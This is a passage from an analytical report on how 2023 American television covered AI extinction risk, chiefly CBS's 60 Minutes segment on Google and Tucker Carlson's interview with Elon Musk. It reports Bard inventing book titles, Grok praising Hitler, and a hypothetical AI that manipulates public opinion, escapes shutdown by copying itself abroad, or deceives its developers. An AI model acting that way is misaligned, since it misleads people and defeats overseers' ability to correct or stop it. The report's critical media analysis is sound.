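Over the next few days Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers (CNA, *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI*, 2026), then called fears of imminent extinction a "hoax". He said the only guardrails the country needed were a smart president and the country itself (Geo News, *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'*, 2026). On 21 September he promised that robots would not be attacking people any time soon (Raw Story, *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas*, 2026). Talk of robots is a distraction, as talk of self-awareness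 was in 2023, because the AI Yudkowsky describes begins as software with an internet connection.

Trump's tone on rules had softened by 29 September, when he met AI executives and called for "tremendous self-regulation" (Raw Story, *Trump baffles with 'tremendous' claim after existential warning about AI*, 2026). Around the same time, a reporter began to challenge him about having called the danger a hoax. The press session ended abruptly (Wilkins, *Trump Handlers Cut Event When He Gets Asked an Extremely Awkward AI Question*, 2026).

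## The 60 Minutes report on Google, April 2023

On 16 April 2023, CBS gave AI about 27 minutes of *60 Minutes*, roughly two of the programme's usual three slots. Correspondent Scott Pelley visited Google's campus in California and the London laboratory of DeepMind, an AI company that Google owns. He treated the subject with awe, whereas the White House press corps had laughed at it. Everyone he interviewed on air worked for Google, and nobody used the word "extinction". One sentence of his narration wrongly said that a program had picked up Bengali by itself.

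### Six interviewees from one company

The fullest text of the broadcast is CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, and Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript* adds the time of each remark. A hand count of the words in CBS's text gives these approximate figures:

| Speaker | Role | Words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Pelley, narrating | CBS correspondent | 1,476 | 39% |
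| Scott Pelley, on camera | | 329 | 9% |
| Sundar Pichai | Chief executive of Google and its parent, Alphabet | 819 | 22% |
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive of DeepMind | 460 | 12% |
| James Manyika | Senior vice president, works on AI and society | 415 | 11% |
| Raia Hadsell | Vice president of research and robotics | 175 | 5% |
| Sissie Hsiao | Vice president, introduced the chatbot Bard | 36 | 1% |
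| Vincent Vanhoucke | Senior director of robotics | 27 | 1% |

Six Google employees spoke a little over half the words in the report, and Pelley spoke the rest. The report is therefore a single-source segment, in which everyone who speaks, other than journalists, comes from one company or one side.

Pelley mentioned other opinions, but he named none of the people who held them, and none of them spoke. He placed Google in a debate between people who hope AI will save humanity and "those who predict doom", and near the end he gave nine words to critics who think "the rush to AI comes too fast". He also said that a few Google employees had quit, some because the company was moving too slowly and others because it was moving too fast. The closest thing to a sceptic's view came from Pichai, who said that some people regard chatbots as "just algorithms" repeating what they have seen online, while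 others think they can create, reason and plan. He recommended humility.

### Wonder and unease

Pelley opened by saying that people may look back on AI as a transformation like fire, agriculture and electricity. This was a version of Pichai's stock comparison. Prakash (2023) pointed out in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be ‘more profound’* that Pichai had been comparing AI to fire and electricity for years.

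The first half was mostly about Bard, which Google had just released to compete with ChatGPT. Pelley gave it a six-word story often attributed to Hemingway, "For sale. Baby shoes. Never worn," and asked it to finish it. Five seconds later Bard had written about a man whose wife could not conceive and a stranger grieving after a miscarriage. Pelley said "Holy Cow!" and then "I am rarely speechless." When Bard turned the story into verse, he found "breathtaking insight into the mystery of faith".

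Manyika explained that Bard predicts the most probable next words from everything it has learned, much as Pelley would say "jelly" if Manyika said "peanut butter and". Pelley said in narration that "it doesn't feel like that", and reported Bard's statement that it helps people "because it makes me happy". He then told Manyika that Bard appeared to be thinking and making judgments. To its credit, CBS also aired Manyika's answer that Bard is not sentient and that "there's nobody there". But Pelley returned to the story several minutes later and asked Pichai how Bard could talk about pain and redemption if it only predicted words.

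The second half began with small robots playing football in London. Pelley said that humans had not programmed them to play, although engineers had used motion capture to teach the software to move like a person and had set scoring as the goal. Hadsell described how the simulated players first chased the ball in a pack, like six-year-olds, and later learned to pass and block. Hassabis then described AlphaZero, a chess program that starts the morning playing at random, beats him by lunchtime and is stronger than the world champion by evening. DeepMind's greatest success was predicting the structures of 200 million proteins. Hassabis said the same work would have taken a billion years in a laboratory, at five years of a doctoral student's time per protein.

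Back in California, a robot fetched Pelley an apple. He said humans had "pulled the forbidden fruit of artificial knowledge" and were starting "the genesis of a new humanity". He wondered whether AI diminished people, and Manyika thought it did not.

The chess and protein scenes were good evidence that machines can far outdo people at particular tasks. Pelley then named artificial general intelligence as the ultimate goal, which was the natural place to ask what such a machine might do to people, but he asked if it would be conscious. Hassabis thought no AI was self-aware yet but one might be someday. The answer has little bearing on the danger, as with Doocy's question about self-awareness. Earlier, when Pelley asked if the pace of change would outstrip people's ability to adapt, Hassabis had called humans "an infinitely adaptable species" and compared AI to smartphones. He signed the statement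 on extinction six weeks later, so he evidently had more to say about the risks than Pelley drew out of him or CBS kept in the report.

The report ended with alignment, which Pichai described as developing AI systems that are "aligned to human values", including morality. He wanted social scientists, ethicists and philosophers to help, and said it was "not for a company to decide". He did not say what might happen if developers failed. The passage lasted 36 seconds, compared with more than two minutes for the football.

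Viewers learned how a few harms would work. Pichai explained that people could fake a video of him or Pelley, and Manyika said that AI would change most jobs and eliminate some. Nobody explained how the larger danger that Pelley hinted at with "doom" would come about. The narration mentioned competition and Pichai mentioned alignment, but nobody connected them to each other or to people dying. Pelley used the word "unsettling" twice, for his experience with Bard and for the moment in history. Near the start, he reported Pichai's view that AI will be "as good or as evil as human nature allows". A viewer who took that literally would worry about bad people using AI but have no reason to worry about a system with its own goals.

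### The invented books and the black box

CBS did its best fact-checking on a list of books that Bard recommended. Manyika had asked Bard about inflation, and it wrote a short essay and suggested five titles. CBS looked them up days later and found that none of them existed. One was *The Inflation Wars: A Modern History* by Peter Temin. Fortune (2023) noted that Temin is a real economist at MIT who has written more than a dozen books. Most people would have believed this was one of them. Pelley told viewers that the industry calls this hallucination, and Pichai conceded that no one in the field had solved it.

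Pelley was less thorough about Bard's safeguards. He said Google had built filters for things like hate speech and bias. He did not mention a finding from 11 days earlier, in a headline on Fortune's *Google AI* page, that a research group had got Bard to produce misinformation on eight out of ten topics. When he asked whether Bard was safe for society, Pichai said, "I think so," because Google had launched it as a limited experiment. Pichai also said that releasing it gradually would let society adjust and let Google learn from users, which was close to the reasoning Altman had given ABC.

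Pelley's sharpest questioning came thirteen minutes in, after Pichai said that people in the field call part of the technology a "black box" because they can't quite tell why a system said something or got it wrong. Pelley pointed out that Google did not fully understand its own system. "And yet," he asked, "you've turned it loose on society?" Pichai replied that he did not think people fully understood how a human mind works either.

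Emily Bender, the University of Washington linguist who had also criticised the pause letter, called this a "rhetorical sleight of hand" in a post that AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* quotes at length. Pelley had asked why a company would release a system it did not understand, and the comparison with human minds does not answer that, because companies do not release human minds. Her objection is hard to answer. Society also has long experience of human behaviour and laws to govern it, while Bard had been available for only weeks. Pelley could have asked what tests Google had run before release, or what result would have stopped it, but in the broadcast he went back to the baby shoes.

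He also didn't ask on air about the pause letter, which was then 18 days old. He may have recorded the interviews before it came out. But Fortune reported in a 31 March headline that Pichai would not commit to a pause, so CBS had two weeks to add a line of narration.

### The Bengali claim

The "black box" remark followed the most disputed 45 seconds of the report. Pelley called "emergent properties" the most mysterious issue and said that some AI systems were teaching themselves skills that nobody expected. His example was a Google program that "adapted, on its own" after someone prompted it in "the language of Bangladesh, which it was not trained to know". Manyika then said that after "very few amounts of prompting in Bengali", the program could "translate all of Bengali".

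Pelley said that Google had not trained the program to know Bengali, whereas Manyika said only that a little prompting was enough to get it to translate. Neither named the program, but a CBS spokesperson told The Daily Beast that it was PaLM, a language model whose technology later went into Bard. *60 Minutes* repeated Pelley's claim on Twitter, writing that the program spoke a foreign language "it was never trained to know".

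Margaret Mitchell (2023), a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face and a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, wrote the next day that this "appears to be a lie". She cited Google's paper on PaLM, which lists the languages in the model's training data. BuzzFeed News reported that Bengali made up 0.026% of the data, and The Daily Beast put it at roughly 194 million tokens (words or pieces of words). These figures are consistent, since PaLM was trained on 780 billion tokens. Fox News reported 0.006%, which would be about 47 million tokens and is probably an error.

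Bengali made up only a fortieth of one per cent of PaLM's training data, but even if each Bengali word took five tokens, that was as much text as several hundred novels contain. Mitchell explained that a model trained on Bengali and then prompted in Bengali will "quite easily slide into what it knows". She also said that no AI can speak a language well if it has never had access to it.

Google spokesperson Jason Post told BuzzFeed News that the company had never claimed to have left Bengali out of PaLM's training. He said Google had trained PaLM to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but not to translate or answer questions, and that PaLM had acquired those abilities "on its own". Pichai had similarly said at Google's developer conference in 2022 that PaLM had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English". CBS did not explain its sentence. One guess is that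 someone there shortened "never taught to translate Bengali" to "not trained to know" it.

Post's account is much more accurate than Pelley's, but it holds only if "trained" means "deliberately trained". Soon afterwards, in a study with Google co-authors called *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) searched PaLM's training data for documents that mixed English with another language, and then for sentences within them that translated each other. They found more than 30 million such pairs across 44 languages, including 43,046 for Bengali and English. The pairs were part of the web pages, conversations and books that Google had collected, and nobody had put them there to teach translation. Pichai's statement in 2022 was therefore wrong.

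It is less clear how much the pairs helped. Briakou and colleagues trained small models with and without them. In a model with one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), removing the pairs cut scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English from 12.5 to 5.1 on BLEU, a standard 100-point scale. In a model eight times larger, the score fell only from 24.0 to 22.2. PaLM has 540 billion parameters and may have depended on the pairs even less, so Google's claim that its achievement was impressive could still have some merit. The experiment doesn't show where PaLM's Bengali came from, because the small models could barely translate languages with as little data as Bengali, with or without the pairs.

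The same study also shows the effect of "very few amounts of prompting". The researchers asked PaLM to translate English sentences into Bengali. When they labelled the answer "Bengali:" in English and gave no examples, it replied in Bengali only about two thirds of the time. Writing the label in Bengali raised the figure to 99.5%, and giving five sample translations raised it to 100%. A one-word label cannot teach a language, so it can only have drawn on Bengali that the model had already learned, as Mitchell had said.

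Bender also objected to Manyika's sentence, calling "all of Bengali" an "unscoped, unsubstantiated claim" and asking how anyone had tested it. Briakou and colleagues tested PaLM's translation on about a thousand sentences from Wikipedia. Given five example translations, PaLM scored 47 out of 100 in Bengali and 71 in French for overlap with human translations. Scores in different languages are not strictly comparable, but a score of 47 does not support the claim that PaLM could translate "all of Bengali".

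Several outlets attributed Pelley's mistake to Google. Analytics India Magazine's *Did Google Bard Really Learn Bengali On its Own?* quoted his narration as Pichai's words, and Quartz described Manyika as discussing how a system taught itself Bengali without training. When the clip spread again, NDTV also credited the claim to Pichai. Only CBS made the false claim on air, but Google's executives share some responsibility for the impression it left, since Manyika's remark did nothing to dispel it. Google corrected the claim when BuzzFeed News asked, but did not respond to The Daily Beast or Fox News. CBS identified the program but made no other comment on the record.

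An editor's note under CBS's transcript says that the text "has been edited to accurately reflect the video above". The note names no passage, and the Bengali claim is still in CBS's text, in the same words as in Rev's transcript of the video, so the note is not a correction of that claim. Another CBS article based on the report, CBS News' *The AI revolution*, leaves out Bengali. It also says that Bard's microchips are more than 100 times faster than the human brain, where Pelley had said 100,000 times, and neither version explains what a brain's speed is. CBS showed the report again on 9 July 2023, according to CBS News' programme listing, but it is unclear whether anyone had changed the Bengali passage.

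### What "emergent" meant

Pelley had borrowed a research term with a narrower meaning. Jason Wei and colleagues popularised it in a June 2022 paper, quoted in *Emergence* (2025), where they called an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". In a typical test, researchers give the same task to models of increasing size. The smaller models do no better than chance, while models above a certain size score well above it. By this definition, an emergent ability can come from skills that the training data covered thoroughly.

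*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) cites studies that use "emergent" more loosely, for any ability the model wasn't explicitly trained to have. PaLM's translation fits this sense, which is roughly what Post meant.

The main dispute since then has been whether the jumps are real. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that they may be a mirage caused by the scoring method, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Suppose a task requires ten correct words in a row, with no credit for getting only nine. A model that gets each word right half the time will pass about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per word it passes 11% of the time, and at 95% it passes 60% of the time. The ability seems to appear suddenly on a chart of passes, even though the model has improved steadily.

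*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Du and colleagues, who disagreed. They found that some abilities appear only once a model's errors in predicting text fall below a certain level, and that this threshold remains even with smoother scoring. Others think larger models are mostly just better at using the examples in a prompt, which is a predictable improvement.

This scientific question is unsettled, and it matters for safety because developers are unlikely to test for a dangerous ability they do not expect. Pelley was therefore right to think emergence worth several minutes of television. But none of these theories involves a model learning a language that is missing from its training data. Bender told BuzzFeed News that talk of mysterious properties makes it harder to write appropriate regulation and lets companies shift responsibility onto their systems. Bjarnason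 (2023), in *Google CEO peddles #AIhype on CBS 60 minutes*, highlighted her observation that people who don't know what is in the training data will naturally find the results surprising.

### Access and publicity

Google had strong commercial reasons to invite CBS in. Microsoft had linked its search engine to a chatbot in February, which threatened Google's search business. By Pelley's figures, Google ran 90% of the world's internet searches. *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google's PR offensive to highlight Bard's flaws* (Fordyce and Murray, 2023) described a normally "press-shy" company that was "very worried" and had gone on the offensive. Pichai gave many interviews and appeared on podcasts that spring. CBS's advance publicity sounded like part of a product launch. *Google unveils never-before-seen text-to-video AI tool* (CBS News) promised viewers a new tool, though neither transcript of the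 report mentions one.

Openness about Bard's faults was part of the campaign, as Fordyce and Murray's headline indicates. Altman had offered his fear as a reason to trust OpenAI, and Pichai offered Google's caution as a reason to trust Google. Pelley largely accepted Pichai's account. He said in his narration that Google was "somewhere in the optimistic middle" and was releasing AI gradually to give people time to adjust. Google would describe itself the same way, but a competitor, a former employee or a critic might have said it was hurrying to catch up with Microsoft.

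The report still has considerable strengths. Few journalists could film inside Google's laboratories and question the heads of both Google and DeepMind, and the audience was far larger than any technical paper's. On YouTube alone, 60 Minutes' *The AI revolution* (2023) has had about four million views. Viewers heard Pichai, one of the most powerful people in the industry, admit that hallucination was unsolved, that society was in some ways unprepared and that nobody fully understood these systems. These admissions carry more weight from him than they would from a critic.

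Critics thought CBS had conceded too much in exchange for the admissions. Brian Merchant, a technology columnist at the *Los Angeles Times*, called it embarrassing that the programme had believed Google without consulting "a credible AI scholar or tech journalist". Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who is not related to Margaret, wanted someone to study the segment as an example of how not to cover AI. Their argument is stronger, because CBS could have kept every admission and still interviewed one outsider, who might have caught the Bengali mistake from a public document. Pelley spoke nearly half of the words, so he could also have made the critics' case in his narration.

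Other outlets made the interview sound more frightening than the broadcast did. CBS News posted a separate clip, *Google CEO shares his concerns about AI*, in which Pelley asked Pichai what kept him up at night. The exchange is in neither transcript of the broadcast. Pichai said that AI could be "very harmful if deployed wrongly", which Bloomberg's *Google CEO Warns Against Rush to Deploy AI Without Oversight* reported as part of the *60 Minutes* interview. The Independent's *Google chief’s ominous warning about AI’s threat to humanity* presented the answer as a warning about a danger to everyone, although Pichai described harm "on a societal level" and did not mention anyone dying. The Guardian's *AI Could Be Very Harmful If Left Unregulated, Warns Google Boss* (Milmo, 2023) reported that he wanted a global framework similar to the treaties on nuclear arms, while viewers of the broadcast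 had heard only of "treaties among nations".

Later that year, Pelley addressed the existential threat directly in an interview with Geoffrey Hinton for the same programme, as the University of Toronto's *Humanity is at a ‘turning point’ with AI* reported.

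## Tucker Carlson's interview with Elon Musk, April 2023

On 17 April 2023, the evening after CBS broadcast its report on Google, Fox News showed the first half of Tucker Carlson's interview with Elon Musk, who ran Tesla, SpaceX and Twitter. CBS had presented Google as a careful company with thoughtful leaders, but Musk told Carlson that Google's co-founder, Larry Page, wanted to build a "digital god" and had called him a "speciesist" for worrying about humans. Musk was the only guest in the four spring items who had come to warn that AI might destroy civilisation. He also used the interview to announce a competitor to ChatGPT.

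### Promotion and running order

Carlson and Musk recorded the interview on 13 April, according to a photo caption in Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023), an Associated Press story. Fox News billed it as a two-night event on the most-watched programme in cable news, which had averaged 3.3 million viewers in March. The announcement, reproduced in *Fox News Channel to air Two Day Carlson-Musk Interview* (2023), listed AI as the first topic, followed by the inside story of Twitter, the future of Tesla and the latest SpaceX launch.

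The network released the interview's two most quoted passages before the programme began. *Here's what Elon Musk and Tucker Carlson will talk about*, Klender's article for a Tesla news site, reported that a preview clip contained Musk's line about the destruction of civilisation. *Elon Musk says he will start 'TruthGPT' AI*, from Reuters, included excerpts about his planned chatbot.

Carlson went on *Fox & Friends* that Monday to promote the interview. According to Fox News, he called AI "as dangerous as nuclear weapons" and said it could destroy everything. He said the "deeper problem" was that AI would control people's understanding of reality and might lie to them "for political effect", not simply that it would become autonomous and "turn us all into slaves". He also said that Microsoft and Google owned ChatGPT. Google did not, but Fox News printed the remark without a correction.

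National Review's recap of the first night starts with regulation and the loss of control, then covers OpenAI, Page and the new chatbot, and ends with Musk's purchase of Twitter and the departure of 80% of its staff. Musk also complained about Mark Zuckerberg's $400 million of election spending, which he thought helped the Democrats. *Elon Details More Dangers of AI, Gov't Intrusion Into Our Twitter DMs* (2023) reports his claim that government agencies had "effectively full access" to Twitter, including private messages, which he planned to let users encrypt. In *Elon Musk warns of AI's impact on elections, calls for US oversight*, Halon (2023) reports that on the second night Musk discussed AI's influence on elections and how a government might shut the machines down.

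AI probably took up at least half of the first night. None of these accounts gives running times, but ten of National Review's fourteen paragraphs about Monday cover AI, as do two of the four in Bateman (2023), written for the website UnHerd.

### What Musk argued

Musk argued from a comparison with chimpanzees, which are stronger and more agile than people but less smart. RICentral's *Musk on AI regulation*, a copy of a Fox write-up, quotes him asking what would happen when something "vastly smarter than the smartest person" came along "in silicon form". He called that moment a singularity, the term for the centre of a black hole, because nobody can tell what comes after it.

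He then said AI was more dangerous than badly designed aircraft or badly made cars, because it had "the potential of civilizational destruction". He called the probability "non-trivial", however small people might think it. The comparison holds only if one multiplies the probability by the damage. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people comes to 80 million expected deaths, which is more than 60 years of road deaths worldwide. Musk didn't do this calculation on air. "Non-trivial" could mean 1% or 30%, and Carlson does not seem to have asked him which he meant.

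News reports soon dropped the qualification. Western Standard, a Canadian news site, quoted the sentence without it. The Associated Press wrote that AI had the potential to "destroy humanity", although destroying a civilisation could leave many people alive. Musk referred to extinction most clearly when he said that his own chatbot would be unlikely to "annihilate" humans.

Musk feared that governments would regulate AI only "after something terrible has happened", when AI "may be in control". This was a direct reply to Altman's case on ABC for learning from early mistakes. But Musk proposed a mild remedy, a new agency that would first seek insight into AI, then consult the industry, then propose rules that the big companies would probably come to accept. That could take years, though he had just signed the pause letter, which called for much faster action.

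Daily Caller News Foundation's *Elon Musk Tells Tucker Carlson AI Could ‘Absolutely’ Take Control Of Civilization* reports that Carlson asked whether AI could really take control, reach a point where nobody could turn it off, and make decisions for people. Musk replied, "Yeah, absolutely," and also said this was "definitely where things are headed". He was sure that AI was heading toward control but vague about the odds of disaster. These views would be consistent if he expected most AI rulers to be kind, but he didn't say whether he did.

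Carlson's best question was a request for Musk to be more precise about what was dangerous, after Carlson had mentioned the fun side of AI, such as songs and college papers. Musk described a superintelligent AI that writes extremely well, keeps learning what convinces people and manipulates public opinion through social media. "How would we even know?" he asked, as quoted in The Daily Wire's *Elon Musk Warns Of Grave Danger That AI Could Pose To Humanity*. Western Standard quoted him as saying "replicates" where The Daily Wire had "manipulates", and National Review also wrote of AI "replicating opinion". The "replicating" wording makes the danger hard to understand.

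The fourth step of the extinction argument is how software without a body could defeat people, and persuasion is a plausible answer. Musk never explained the third step, why an AI would want to defeat them. He came closest on Tuesday, when he said that people would use AI as a tool in elections and then wondered, "are they using the tool or is the tool using them?"

Musk said that he used to stay at the house of Larry Page, Google's co-founder, and argue with him about AI safety, at a time when Google had about three quarters of the world's AI talent. When he asked how they would make sure humanity was all right, according to Musk, Page called him a speciesist, someone who unfairly favours his own species. Musk said there were witnesses but named none in the passage that Futurism published, and the site was still waiting for Google's comment. If true, the story is important because it suggests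 that one of the most powerful people in the field did not share the goal of keeping humans in charge. Viewers had only Musk's word for this account of a former friend and future competitor.

On Tuesday Musk also said that the government should be able to cut power to data centres if software commands failed or administrator passwords "somehow stopped working", though he saw no need to blow them up now. He admitted that he had no precise answer. An AI that had copied itself to other countries would survive a power cut at one building, and Musk had agreed the night before that AI might become impossible to turn off. Still, a government could prepare the measure he proposed, and Jean-Pierre had offered nothing comparable at the White House.

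### Would a curious AI spare people?

Musk said he would start "TruthGPT", a "maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe". He thought it might be the best path to safety because such an AI would be unlikely to annihilate humans, who are "an interesting part of the universe". He again compared this to how humans treat chimpanzees. botified's *Elon Musk's wild interview with Tucker Carlson about AI* quotes him as saying that people could hunt them all down, but "we're actually glad that they exist" and try to protect their habitat.

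Chimpanzees are endangered, mostly because people cut down their forests, hunt them and pass diseases to them. Few of the people responsible hate chimpanzees or find them boring. Musk had used the same comparison as a warning in an earlier interview, reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*. He said that humans pushed other primates into very small habitats after becoming much smarter than them, and that this was why so few gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees were left.

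The argument also proves too little, because something interesting can be worth keeping only in small numbers, in captivity or in a database. Biologists are fascinated by mice and still kill millions of them. If an AI kept a few thousand people for study, humanity would survive only in the narrowest sense and lose everything else. It would also fail the test Musk set in the same interview: "will humanity control its destiny or not?"

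An AI that wants to understand the universe could always use more computers, energy and instruments, because it would always have more to learn. This makes curiosity close to the worst case for the reasoning about resources in the third step. People would be safe only if the AI found them more interesting than whatever it could learn by using their land and power for something else.

All of this assumes that Musk could give an AI the goal of understanding the universe. According to the second step of the extinction argument, he could not. A chatbot can give true answers without wanting to understand the universe, let alone being fond of its inhabitants, but Musk did not make this distinction.

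Musk's concern about honesty is the sound part of his proposal. Safety tests are of little use on an AI that deceives its developers, so training one to deceive would be, as he put it, a "path to AI dystopia". In *Elon Musk slams AI 'bias' and calls for 'TruthGPT'* (Zahn, 2023), Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic, agreed that unsolved problems with truthfulness are a safety risk, but thought Musk was wrong to tie truth to political correctness.

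### The warning and the grievance

Musk complained to Carlson that OpenAI was "training the AI to lie". He largely meant that ChatGPT would comment on some subjects and refuse others, and that political correctness was another way of being untruthful. Political bias was a real issue, and Kathleen Carley, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Zahn that critics trace it to training text that many consider left-leaning. But an AI's political bias does not determine whether it could kill everyone.

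Carlson had good reason to prefer the grievance, which suited a programme about liberal elites and needed no technical explanation. A reworded version of his introduction, *Could artificial intelligence pose a threat to humanity?* (2023), suggests that he told viewers the Democratic Party had some control over OpenAI. None of the reports of the interview contains evidence of such control. A viewer who believed this would conclude that AI was dangerous because of who owned it, and that a better owner, which Musk was offering to be, could fix it.

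After Musk described Microsoft with OpenAI and Google with DeepMind as the two heavyweights in AI, Carlson said, "So it seems like the world needs a third option." Musk agreed and said he would try to create one, though he was starting very late. The botified newsletter wrote that the exchange sounded rehearsed. Carlson may only have been a sympathetic host finishing his guest's thought, but he made the case for a third option before Musk did.

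In most of his reported questions, Carlson invited Musk to explain himself or confirm something alarming, such as what Page had said, whether AI could take control, and how it would affect democracy. He does not appear to have asked how Musk knew any of it or what Musk's critics would say, and he didn't bring in a second guest who might have asked. He had at least one candidate in James Barrat, whom he had interviewed before and who wrote a 2013 book on AI and the end of the human era. Barrat quoted Stephen Hawking in the Washington Examiner's *Humans must create ‘friendly’ machines as artificial intelligence gets smarter, author says*, saying that the short-term problem is who controls AI and the long-term problem is whether anyone can. Carlson kept returning to the short-term problem in his interview with Musk.

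Reactions to the interview followed the same pattern. The day after Musk warned viewers about the dangers of AI, the Fox Business host Stuart Varney admired him for not seeming "scared of anything", in a segment reproduced by DP Tribune. Zahn, at ABC News, interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky three weeks after Yudkowsky's essay warning that AI would kill everyone, but quoted him only on how hard it is to draw political lines for a chatbot. Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, told Zahn of Musk's idea of truth, "I think what he means by 'truth' is 'agrees with me.'"

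### Musk's interests, on Fox and on CNBC

Musk told Carlson's viewers that he had helped to create OpenAI. He said he came up with its name and concept, intending it as a counterweight to Google, but then took his "eye off the ball", and he complained that it was now a commercial company close to Microsoft. He also said he wanted to build a rival. Viewers don't seem to have heard that he had already formed a company, X.AI Corp., on 9 March, five weeks before the interview and 20 days before the pause letter appeared.

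No report of the interview describes either man mentioning the letter, although Fox News mentioned it on its website in *Elon Musk to Tucker Carlson*. Other outlets headlined the tension between Musk's warnings about AI and his investment in it. The Associated Press noted that his announcement came weeks after he had called for a halt, and Duffy and Maruf, in *Elon Musk warns AI could cause 'civilization destruction'*, added for CNN "even as he invests in it". The Washington Times (2023) also mentioned Tesla, whose self-driving software was under federal investigation while Musk was citing his experience of car regulation as a credential.

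Viewers had a right to know about Musk's commercial interest, since a latecomer to AI would benefit if the leading companies paused for six months. But that interest doesn't mean he was insincere. In 2014, before OpenAI existed and long before he had a chatbot to sell, he called AI probably "our biggest existential threat" (Fortune, 2023).

A month later, on 16 May, David Faber of the business channel CNBC interviewed Musk live at Tesla's factory in Texas. They talked mostly about cars and Twitter, but near the end Faber asked for the percentage chance that AI "will destroy humanity". Musk answered in about a hundred words without giving a percentage (transcript in CNBC, 2023). He saw a "strong probability" that AI would make life much better and "some chance" that it would destroy humanity. He hoped that chance was small but said it was "not zero".

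Faber then brought up the pause. Musk said his friend Max Tegmark, a physicist, had wanted him to sign the letter. Musk said he had known it would be futile but wanted his recommendation on the record. "But you're starting X.AI," Faber said, and asked how it would differ from OpenAI. Musk said this was not the moment to talk about it.

| Fact about Musk | Carlson's viewers | Faber's viewers |
|---|---|---|
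| Helped found OpenAI | Told | Told |
| Gave it money | Told, apparently without a sum | About $50 million |
| Planned a competitor | Told, as TruthGPT | Told, as X.AI |
| Formed the company before the pause letter | Apparently not told | Not told |
| Signed the pause letter | Apparently not told | Told |
| Had another stake in AI through Tesla | Apparently not told | Told at length |

Faber learned more about Musk's position in a few minutes than Carlson did over two nights, mainly by asking about things Musk had done. But he never asked how AI would destroy humanity, so his viewers heard only that it could, while Carlson's heard at least part of an explanation of how. Musk told the Page story on both programmes, and on CNBC he called it the "final straw" that led him to start OpenAI. Neither host pointed out that Musk had created OpenAI because he distrusted Google, and was now creating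 a third laboratory because he distrusted OpenAI, so his worry about a careless competitor had twice led him to add another competitor.

### From TruthGPT to Grok

Fox dropped Carlson less than a week after the second part aired. On 9 May he announced that he would relaunch his programme on Twitter, which Musk owned (Prakash, 2023, *Tucker Carlson is relaunching his show on Elon Musk's Twitter*). Nothing suggests that either man had this in mind in April.

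Musk dropped the name TruthGPT but kept the idea. In July 2023 he introduced the company as xAI and said its goal was to understand the true nature of the universe. In November it released a chatbot called Grok to some Twitter users. The company built one of the world's largest computing clusters in Memphis and was soon training models well beyond GPT-4, the limit proposed in the letter he had signed. xAI bought Twitter, by then renamed X, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026.

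Grok's later behaviour raised doubts about the political side of the proposal. In July 2025, after xAI had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well supported, it praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". The company apologised and changed its instructions. Days later, users of a new version noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's own posts before answering questions on subjects such as immigration and Israel, much as Etzioni had predicted. Both episodes show that a chatbot's behaviour can differ greatly from its developers' description of it, and a developer who wanted to instil curiosity about the universe would face the same difficulty. They are not evidence about whether a curious superintelligence would spare people.

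By 2026 much of xAI's safety team had left. Musk told critics that safety was everyone's job, and dismissed safety departments as powerless bodies meant to reassure outsiders. Some people who followed his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that year concluded that he no longer cared much whether humans survived, as long as conscious and intelligent machines did, which is roughly the opinion he had attributed to Page.

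## Who was invited to speak and which dangers got airtime

The nine people whom ABC, CBS and Tucker Carlson interviewed in those four items all held senior posts at companies building AI. Four items are a poor sample of a year's television, especially when people remember them because they were unusual. Larger counts suggest that relying on industry sources was normal but that paying so much attention to extinction was unusual. Most of these counts cover newspapers and websites, so applying them to television takes some guesswork.

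### What the television archives can measure

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, made one of the few counts of AI coverage on American television in 2023. This was the search for mentions of ChatGPT in which CNBC ranked first, an unsurprising result because many of CNBC's viewers own shares in Microsoft and Google. According to the centre's article in Columbia Journalism Review, CNN and Fox News both covered education, the workplace and jobs. Fox News also covered political bias, with one host calling ChatGPT a "woke superweapon", and often mentioned Elon Musk.

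The data came from the Internet Archive's collection of television news, which the Tow Center searched through GDELT, a project that indexes news from around the world. GDELT divides each channel's output into 15-second blocks and searches the closed captions for a term. A channel's score is the share of blocks that contain the term. The score is useful for comparing channels or following a word over time, but it is a poor measure of how thoroughly anyone discussed a subject. If the speakers in a ten-minute conversation about AI say "ChatGPT" only twice, the conversation counts for half a minute at most, the same as two passing mentions.

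Extinction is even harder to search for, because the speakers in the spring items mostly used other words. Rebecca Jarvis said "the end of the world", Peter Doocy said everyone would "die" and Musk talked about "civilizational destruction". A search for "extinction" would miss most of these remarks, and a search for "end of the world" would return many unrelated segments about asteroids and football. Captions also don't show tone, such as whether the host was laughing.

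Stanford University's Cable TV News Analyzer detects faces in news footage, identifies public figures, adds up their screen time and matches the footage to transcripts, according to Stanford HAI's *Scrutinizing Cable News* (2020). At its launch the tool covered more than 270,000 hours of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC, going back to January 2010. A researcher could use it to find out how long Altman's face appeared on each channel in May 2023 and which words were spoken while he was on screen.

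The analyzer leaves out ABC, CBS and CNBC, so it misses two of the four spring items and the channel that mentioned ChatGPT most. It also measures screen time rather than speaking time, so footage of Altman arriving at a hearing counts even if a reporter is talking over it. Software that recognises public figures will also identify Musk more reliably than a linguist making a first appearance. These problems are manageable, but nobody seems to have used either tool to publish a count of who discussed AI on American television in 2023 or how often they mentioned human extinction.

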